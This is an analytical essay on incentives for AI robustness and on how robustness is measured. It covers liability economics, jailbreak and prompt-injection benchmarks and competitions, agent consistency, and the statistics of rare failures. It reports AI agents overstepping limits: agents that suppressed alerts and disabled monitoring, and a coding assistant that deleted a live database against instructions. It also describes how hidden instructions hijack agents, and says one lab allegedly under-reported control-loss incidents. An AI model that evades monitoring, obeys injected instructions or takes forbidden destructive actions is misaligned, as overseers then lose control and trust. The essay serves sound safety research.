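A company can't lose more than it has. If a failure would do damage L, and the company's assets are worth A, its financial gain from making the failure less likely is at most

(fall in probability) × (the smaller of L and A).

Suppose a fix costing $20 million would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. Society gains

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × $1 trillion = $90 million

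in expectation, so the fix is well worth buying. But a company worth $50 billion would be bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Its own expected gain is

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × $50 billion = $4.5 million,

and it declines.

Economists of law call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay in full what a court might order. Shavell gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 treats the risk of a $100,000 liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one. Shavell also considers an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may take too few precautions at the plant, and it may also build a plant that it shouldn't have built. An AI company faces both decisions when it chooses how carefully to test a model and whether to train it.

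In Shavell's model, a potential injurer chooses a level of care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The best level for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected damage. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any accident it causes, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care, and above that threshold care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less than the proper level of care. Shavell found that having few assets reduces care less under this rule, because taking proper care removes the injurer's liability, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

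In the $1 trillion example, a negligence rule hardly helps. If courts regard the $20 million fix as proper care, a company that skips it faces an expected liability of 0.0001 × $50 billion, or $5 million, and a company that buys it faces none. The fix is therefore worth $5 million to the company, compared with $4.5 million under strict liability. For the fix to be worth its price, the company would need assets of about $200 billion under the negligence rule and $222 billion under strict liability.

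The largest technology companies are worth more than that, so the calculation doesn't show that every AI developer would refuse. A company with $1 trillion that expected to pay for all the damage would gain the full $90 million. But for the same expected loss, a company has less reason to act when the disaster is larger and rarer. If the fix cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, society's expected gain would still be $90 million, but the trillion-dollar company's would be only $900,000.

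The people who run a company also have a personal reason to prevent disasters that could kill them. Suppose the $1 trillion disaster would kill all 5,000 of the $50 billion company's staff, and that the company values each life at $10 million. That adds another $4.5 million to its gain from the fix and brings the total to $9 million, which is still less than half the cost of the fix. The company's incentive is weaker if it can escape liability. Victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm, and after a large enough disaster there may be no working court to sue in.

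Shavell (2005) considered minimum asset requirements for anyone who engages in a dangerous activity, and compulsory liability insurance. A $1 trillion minimum would exclude almost every AI company. Insurance is better in principle, because a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million without the fix and $10 million with it, so the company would save $90 million by spending $20 million. The company wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. The insurer would also need to be able to pay out $1 trillion, and to check whether the fix had reduced failures from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand. Shavell warned in an earlier paper that insurance can make customers less careful when insurers can't observe how careful they are.

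Outside researchers can also help by lowering the price of the same fix. If they get it down to $4 million, the $50 billion company will buy it out of self-interest. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend lowering the cost of safety features for roughly this reason, since future decision-makers will weigh costs and benefits, and researchers can change the costs in advance. None of the resulting reduction in risk would have happened without the researchers, even though the company pays for the final step.

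### Rare failures that companies do pay to prevent

By the same calculation, a company should care about rare failures when the loss falls on it and is smaller than its assets, because the cap on its losses then has no effect.

Operators of self-driving cars have a financial reason to prevent rare failures. A fatal crash is rare per mile, but a large fleet drives enough miles for such crashes to occur, and investigators can usually establish which car was involved. Suppose a fleet has one fatal crash a year, which costs its operator $20 million in compensation and lost business. Halving the rate would save the operator $10 million a year. The operator could also lose permission to run its cars, which may cost much more than the compensation.

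Car companies have spent heavily on handling unusual situations. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that Tesla was using petabytes of driving data to improve robustness and still hadn't solved the problem. They took this as evidence that more of the usual training doesn't produce reliability. The same effort is equally good evidence that a company will pay for reliability in rare cases when it can't sell its product without it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the problem has proved more tractable than it looked in 2022. But a fatal crash is a modest financial loss for a company of that size, so the industry's record is weak evidence of whether it would pay to prevent a failure that disabled every car in a country at once.

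Prompt injection is a closer test because it involves an attacker, who hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping that an AI agent will read them and follow them instead of its user's. An attacker might trick an agent with access to a company's email into forwarding confidential files. Business customers care about this, and a supplier whose agents fell for such attacks could lose contracts, so suppliers have a commercial reason to work on worst-case reliability.

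That reason has limits. A customer can't easily tell a resistant agent from one that nobody has seriously attacked yet, and may choose on price or ordinary performance instead. The contract may also leave most of the loss with the customer, and the stolen files may concern people who aren't party to it. A supplier that could compensate one customer might be unable to compensate all of them if the same hidden text worked on every copy of its agent. Commercial pressure should therefore work best against attacks that are frequent, visible and limited in size.

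### The Binance theft

The October 2026 theft from Binance shows how a company behaves when it bears most of a very large loss. Hackers took $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. AI had only a small part in the attack, and Roberts (2026) wrote in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that there is no evidence that AI agents directly carried it out. The case is therefore evidence about security spending in general rather than about the reliability of AI models.

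*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's account of the theft. In June, an engineer downloaded a malicious program while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance found the program and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team that managed its cryptocurrency wallets. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist and downloaded an assignment containing malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, according to *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). They began moving the money nine days later.

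Other companies helped freeze about $2.85 billion of the stolen money, leaving a loss of roughly $3.5 billion. Binance promised to repay its customers in full. Roberts reports that it was drawing on reserve funds and would presumably cover the rest from its income. Because the company could afford the loss, the cap on liability didn't weaken its incentive to prevent thefts. A precaution that cut the annual chance of such a theft by one percentage point would have been worth $35 million a year to Binance.

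Binance had been paying for protection. It says it stopped 57 attempts by suspected North Korean hackers in 2026. If the intrusions of June and September were the only other attempts, its success rate was about 97%, but the other 3% led to large losses. Binance also said it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke the attackers' access during the attack. The hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft.

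After the theft, Binance tightened its controls on devices and wallets, expanded its AI-based detection of unusual behaviour and hired an outside firm to review the incident. This fits the view that companies pay for worst-case protection once they have suffered a loss. It gives less reason to expect them to protect against losses that they can't survive or haven't yet experienced. We can't tell from one theft whether Binance had spent too little or had spent a sensible amount and been unlucky. But it had no plan for revoking access, which suggests that even a company with billions of its own money at risk can neglect cheap preparation for the worst case. Outside work on the worst case could therefore be valuable even where the financial incentives are sound, because the company may not know what to buy.

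### California's suit against OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face differed from the Binance theft in who bore the loss. OpenAI's agents harmed another company, so OpenAI would suffer only through its reputation, its customers or the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports Bonta's view that OpenAI's poor security practices had made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

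California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also wants the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop those violations. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

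The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the two defendants would pay $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a large AI company. If each of a million customers misled about safety counts as one, they would pay $5 billion. Court orders and the surrender of profits could matter more than either penalty.

A suit like this also avoids part of the judgment-proof problem, because it follows a small disaster. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. OpenAI can still pay and change how it works. By penalising companies for warning incidents, courts can give them a reason to prevent the failures that might lead to a catastrophe, without having to collect $1 trillion after one. This works only if the catastrophe has smaller precursors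 and the company reports them. The alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 is worrying for that reason. It also matters for commercial incentives, because customers can't reward a company for avoiding failures they never hear about.

The suit is weak evidence that liability has already changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI said in a report on 26 August that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, before Bonta's office announced its investigation in September. Some other pressure, or the prospect of legal trouble, must have prompted those promises. The state disputes, among other things, whether they go far enough. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts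 and disable monitoring.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is a fair point about economics, whether or not it succeeds as a defence. A company that alone pays for slower and more careful testing can lose ground to its competitors, and a suit against one company changes the others' behaviour only if they expect to be sued too.

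Critch's ratings rest partly on the related idea that regulators and courts find it easier to demand something that is technically feasible. If a method for meeting a demand is ten years of research away, companies can argue that nobody could meet it, but that argument is much harder to make once the method exists. So research on rare failures can change what the law requires of companies as well as what they choose to buy. This supports a higher score for robustness research than the 1 out of 10 Critch gave it.

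### Could better robustness speed up deployment?

Critch's low score also reflected a worry that progress on robustness would mostly help companies deploy more AI sooner. An agent that resists prompt injection can be trusted with a bank account, and a model that almost never fails can be used in a hospital or a power grid. In that sense worst-case robustness is itself a capability, because it lets people use AI where they now can't. The tests that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend could miss this effect completely, since a defence may double the number of things people use a model for without improving the model's accuracy on typical tasks.

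Paul Christiano challenged the argument in a comment under Critch's post. Critch confirmed in reply that the argument roughly assumes companies release a system when its reliability reaches a fixed level. Under that assumption, better research leads companies to release the system sooner but doesn't make the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for instance by releasing a system when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough.

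Suppose reliability and speed are both scored in points, each improves by 10 points a year, and new research adds 10 points to reliability. Under Critch's fixed threshold for reliability, the system is released a year earlier and is as reliable as it would have been without the research. Under Christiano's threshold for the sum of the two scores, the system is released six months earlier and is 5 points more reliable and 5 points slower. Critch replied that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that a fixed reliability threshold is roughly right.

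Both models assume that companies can see how reliable a system is. If companies judge a system by its ordinary performance, as the counterfactual argument supposes, a defence against failures that nobody has noticed won't make them release it any sooner, so the whole benefit is to safety. If they insist on worst-case reliability, as in self-driving cars, research on it will speed up deployment, but they would have paid for much of that research anyway. The worry about speeding up deployment is therefore most serious for the kinds of robustness that safety researchers already had the least reason to work on.

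A defence may fix the failures a company can see but leave the worst ones in place. The company may then release the system more widely because it looks safe. Suppose the defence cuts the chance of a dangerous failure on each task from one in a million to one in ten million, and the company responds by raising use from one million tasks to 20 million. The expected number of dangerous failures doubles, from one to two. If the new tasks include running a power grid, each failure may also do more damage than before. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates false confidence and leads to earlier deployment. They answered that many companies lacked credible safety efforts to be confident about, though researchers should be on guard in the future. That answer is weaker now that the leading companies have safety teams and publish what they find.

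## Which robustness measures improve as models become more capable

Companies put most of their effort into making models more capable, so safety researchers would have little reason to work on resistance to rare or deliberately provoked failures if it came as a by-product. Researchers can test whether it does by checking, across many models, whether the more capable ones resist attacks better. Some robustness scores closely track general capability, while others hardly rise with it at all. Ordinary reliability has also improved unevenly, with AI agents becoming much more accurate but not much more consistent.

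### Scoring capability and safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of models on a wide range of safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to track progress. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, a company can train a bigger model, report a higher score and call the model safer, without any differential safety progress. They checked each benchmark in four steps:

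1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and medicine. This gave a table with one row per model and one column per test.
2. They rescaled each column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that tests with widely spread marks wouldn't dominate.
3. They found the weighted combination of the twelve columns on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. A model's total under this weighting is its capability score.
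4. They arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the rank correlation between safety scores and capability scores. They call the result the capabilities correlation.

If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled mark on test j, and wⱼ is the weight on that test, the capability score is

cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂.

The scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, the most capable model in the set, to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model.

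A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Exactly opposite orders would give −100%.

The correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a safety score that rises from 50 to 51 as models become more capable can have the same correlation as one that rises from 50 to 90. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would have a correlation near zero.

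The twelve capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is about as closely tied to capability as another capability test. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low, and they judged around half of the safety benchmarks they examined to be closely tied to capability.

### Hard questions and hostile prompts

The robustness benchmarks gave very different results:

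| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions written to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, swapped words and added sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks, altered by stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Harmful requests followed by a computer-optimised string of text | −28.4% |
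| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people had used online | −31.4% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Harmful requests reworded by an attacking language model | −42.8% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Photographs altered pixel by pixel to fool the network | −41.8% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For the two image tests, capability means accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The gradient attack calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, then changes each pixel by up to 8/255, four times the limit in the earlier sloth example.

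Ren and colleagues conclude that fixed test sets are more likely than attacks made against the model itself to end up measuring capability. ANLI consists of questions chosen because they fooled the best models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Those questions may have measured something distinctive about those models. For a model trained years later, they are only hard questions, and a more capable model gets more of them right. The old attacks in AdvGLUE, such as typos and swapped words, hardly changed what the test measured, since GLUE, the unaltered original, had a 61.7% correlation with capability.

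The distinction between average-case and worst-case reliability makes these results less surprising. A model's score on a fixed set of questions is an average over that distribution, even if someone chose the questions to make models fail. Only a search for inputs that make the particular model fail comes close to measuring its worst case.

But this reading doesn't fully fit the language results, because the three jailbreak sets were also fixed. Their attacks came from a collection that other researchers had prepared against other models, and the tests measured whether those attacks transferred. Of the eight tests in the table, only the gradient attack targeted the network under test.

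A difference in what the tests measure may better explain the language results. ANLI questions have right answers, which more capable models are more likely to find, while jailbreaks test whether a model will refuse a harmful request. A model can fully understand such a request and still comply.

RuLES, a benchmark that tests whether models obey simple rules, allows a cleaner comparison because it has a non-adversarial basic version and a version in which the user tries to trick the model into breaking the rules. The correlation between scores and capability was 41.6% on the basic version and 16.1% on the adversarial one.

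### How much the 2024 correlations can bear

The negative correlations support the claim that jailbreak resistance didn't rise with capability, but they don't establish that it fell. With 26 models, two unrelated scores would have a rank correlation between about −39% and 39% in 95% of cases. Two of the three jailbreak results fall inside that range, and the third is only just outside it. Eight of the 26 models also belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, so the sample contains less independent information than 26 unrelated models would.

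Jailbreak tests count failed attacks, so a weak model can also pass because it can't do what the attacker asks, such as write working malware, rather than because it refuses. This probably explains much of what Ren and colleagues found in 27 base models, which hadn't yet been trained as chat assistants. The correlations between capability and scores on the jailbreak sets ranged from −61.5% to −79.2%. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the correlation was −65.5%, compared with −18.2% for chat models.

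The two image results come from different sets of models, so they don't show that the same networks did well on one test and badly on the other. The gradient attack was tested on adversarially trained networks, including 15 entries for ResNet50, mostly versions trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, so a negative correlation in such a set may reflect that trade-off more than any general effect of capability.

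Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a safety score that rises with capability may be rising because of the training. A new defence could also create a correlation where none existed, if developers applied it mainly to their most capable models. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the correlations as training methods change.

They also warn against predicting these results by argument alone. One argument they call dubious is the one behind worst-case research, that robustness is about corner cases and so must be separate from general ability, just as being able to survive poison doesn't make a person cleverer. They give equally plausible arguments for the opposite view. One is that a superintelligent system would surely not be fooled by a few altered pixels. Another is that poor robustness kept self-driving cars off the roads, so fixing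 it would itself be a gain in capability.

The corner-case argument applies equally well to ImageNet-A and the gradient attack, yet ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with capabilities and the gradient attack had a correlation of −41.8%. Someone who had distinguished a fixed set of hard examples from an active search for a model's failures might have predicted the difference. But it is much easier to see that this distinction matters once the results are known, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

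### Larger models under attack

Size is the easiest part of capability to isolate, because some developers release the same model in many sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They trained the models to classify texts, then searched for a short string that would flip a model's answer when added to a text. They attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly, so its ordinary errors didn't count as successful attacks.

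The effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, larger models were no more robust.

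Size helped more consistently when Howe and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests. Each larger model was more robust than the next smaller one. They think this is because the models had received safety training and larger models learn more from each example. If so, increasing a model's size makes safety training more effective but doesn't replace it.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compared small language models from different developers and found almost no overall relationship between model size and the success of attacks (a correlation of 0.11). For two methods that use readable text, however, larger models were noticeably easier to attack, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. The suggested reason is that larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

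### Competitions between attackers and agents

Public competitions come closer to a real worst case, because human attackers can see what works and try again. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) invited people to attack agents built on 22 leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules. The organisers then ran the best attacks against 19 models and compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models resisted the attacks slightly better overall, but there were many exceptions. For example, attackers succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar capabilities.

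AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of roughly 0.31). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies describes the same data as showing a positive but undramatic trend. All three accounts rest on a single competition, so they count as one piece of evidence.

A second competition used different scenarios and newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models. Participants hid instructions in emails, code or web pages. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer didn't reveal it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was again only weakly linked to capability,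 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to attack, was also highly capable.

Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so participants weren't running out of weaknesses to find. Participants had the advantage of reading the preceding conversation and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger, so the rates are closer to an upper bound on this kind of weakness than to a forecast of real attacks.

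*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, planted instructions in the files, terminal output and other material that 19 models encountered during long computing tasks. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-3B, which can run on a laptop, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeeded between 3.2% and 41.9% of the time, depending on the model. The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, though with only 19 models a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

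The main finding of 2024, that general capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack, has held up at least through GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The weak relationship seems to have changed direction, with more capable models now doing slightly better instead of slightly worse. These comparisons don't include the stronger models involved in the incidents of July 2026, and a new generation could break the pattern.

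### Effort matters more than capability

AISI attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much work developers put into their defences. Its testers have found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they have tested, but some systems took much longer to break than others. For one leading system, they needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse, using a publicly known attack. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

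The later system may also have been more capable, so that comparison can't separate defensive effort from capability. Davies gives a comparison within a single model, where attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same, so it can't explain the thirtyfold difference. The developer had concentrated its defences on biology, for instance by adding separate classifiers to detect dangerous conversations.

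This evidence only partly supports the argument about incentives. As advocates of worst-case research say, robustness doesn't improve automatically as models do. But companies have paid for a good deal of it in biology, where a failure could be catastrophic, even though few customers would notice the improvement. A weak correlation between a robustness measure and capability therefore doesn't show that companies will neglect the problem.

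### More reasoning at run time

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer without retraining them. In principle, this gives a model more chance to notice that a request is a trick. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Longer reasoning made the models more robust against a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks, so the improvement came from general reasoning. In some important cases, however, extra reasoning didn't help.

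Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, as long as the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One possible explanation is that every extra step gives the model another chance to write something harmful, so a small risk at each step adds up over a long chain. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers have methods of extracting it and some models call outside tools while they reason.

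The benefit of extra reasoning also seems to depend on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when an attack resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training brings attacks closer to that data, so extra reasoning helps robust models most. In tests across several models and attack types, weaker models gained from longer reasoning when the attacks were mild enough.

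The results of the 2025 agent competition, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, were less encouraging. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning had a negligible effect on o3-mini. Reasoning at run time is the best candidate so far for a general capability that also improves worst-case behaviour. But it seems to work mainly by helping a model apply rules it has already learned, so much of the outcome again depends on the developer's safety training.

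### The same task five times

All of these studies involve an attacker or questions chosen to be difficult. Rabanser and colleagues measured how reliability had changed without either. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

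Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They then calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs
- robustness to tool failures, changes of format and rewording
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
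- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results

Two common measures show why repeated runs matter. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ,

and the agent's overall figures are the averages over all tasks.

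Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 80%. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. The other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |

The erratic agent is better for someone who can check answers and try again, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. The steady agent is better for an airline that lets it issue refunds unattended. The airline can also find out which tasks the steady agent fails at and give those to people.

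Rabanser and colleagues found a wide gap between the two measures in real agents, which often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. Run-to-run consistency had barely improved in two years and was low for every model, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers wherever the settings allowed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

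Other measures did improve. Recent models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence in a task, they succeeded closer to 80% of the time. They also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents already handled tool failures and format changes well, but some still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, particularly on GAIA.

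Better calibration didn't always help agents tell which tasks they would fail. An agent that solves 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the tasks it fails as for those it solves. Newer models had become better at separating likely successes from likely failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some had got worse.

### What the consistency score leaves out

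Part of the slow progress on consistency may come from the way Rabanser and colleagues score it. For a task with success rate p, the consistency of outcomes is

(2p − 1)²,

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% on every task sees its consistency fall from 0.64 to 0, although its pass^5 rises from 0.001% to about 3%. This may be one reason why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. They can be consistent by failing every time.

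Five runs per task is also a small sample. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0 but would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and will sometimes all have the same result.

The overall reliability score has a different problem, which makes progress look faster than it is. Its predictability component is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual outcome. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone. Some of the modest rise in overall reliability may therefore just reflect higher accuracy.

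These problems don't undermine the basic finding, because the gap between pass@k and pass^k doesn't depend on either score. The study is still narrow, though. It used two benchmarks with one agent setup for each, and it relied on GPT-4o to judge rule-breaking.

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, so perfect accuracy would make separate work on consistency unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think it matters little in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and people keep giving them harder ones. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely someone can leave them unattended.

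### Where the average-case and worst-case split breaks down

Consistency is an average-case property because the tasks are ordinary, nobody is attacking the model, and pass^k is itself an average over tasks. Customers also care about it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. By the usual argument, this gives companies enough incentive to improve consistency without help. But consistency has still lagged behind accuracy, which suggests that the problem is technically hard or that current training isn't aimed at it.

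Safety researchers therefore can't decide which problems to leave to companies just by asking whether a failure needs an adversary. Ordinary progress has largely solved ANLI, which began as an adversarial test, but has done little to improve run-to-run consistency, which can fail without an adversary. Outside work on consistency could still be useful, though companies would have strong commercial reasons to adopt or duplicate the results.

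How much an agent's inconsistency matters for safety depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If a person reviews each step, inconsistency is mostly an annoyance. If the agent acts alone, it can fail badly at a task it has handled correctly before. In one of the incidents that prompted the study, a coding assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and no attacker was involved.

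## How to estimate failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Running an agent five times on each task can show that it is inconsistent, but not whether it fails catastrophically once in a million runs. Even a long record without failures proves less than most people expect. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

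p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand such trials show that the rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

### Three billion hours without a failure

By this rule, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives one catastrophic failure per billion hours as the most frequently quoted limit for civil aircraft. Even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

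The test would also reject many good systems. One that averages exactly one failure per billion hours has only a 5% chance of passing, and one that is ten times better still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more testing to restore the original bound.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but not enough to make the test practical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and test budgets rarely covered more than ten copies.

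They also rejected having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Like redundant monitors, the versions help much less if they fail together, and confirming that they fail independently takes as much testing as confirming the original claim. Littlewood and Strigini add that an input on which one version fails is probably a difficult one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

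Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover enough miles without a death, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. But putting 10,000 unproven cars on the road is already deployment, and Kalra concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test.

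Could a tester combine a short test with other reasons for confidence? Littlewood and Strigini worked out what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of at least another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. Someone who starts out confident in the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that confidence comes from the starting belief. In one example, a tester who wants to expect a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand has to more or less believe it from the start.

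Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the test much either. The most common bugs turn up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to find out is to run the system for a long time again. This retesting is even more necessary after retraining a neural network, because retraining may change its behaviour anywhere.

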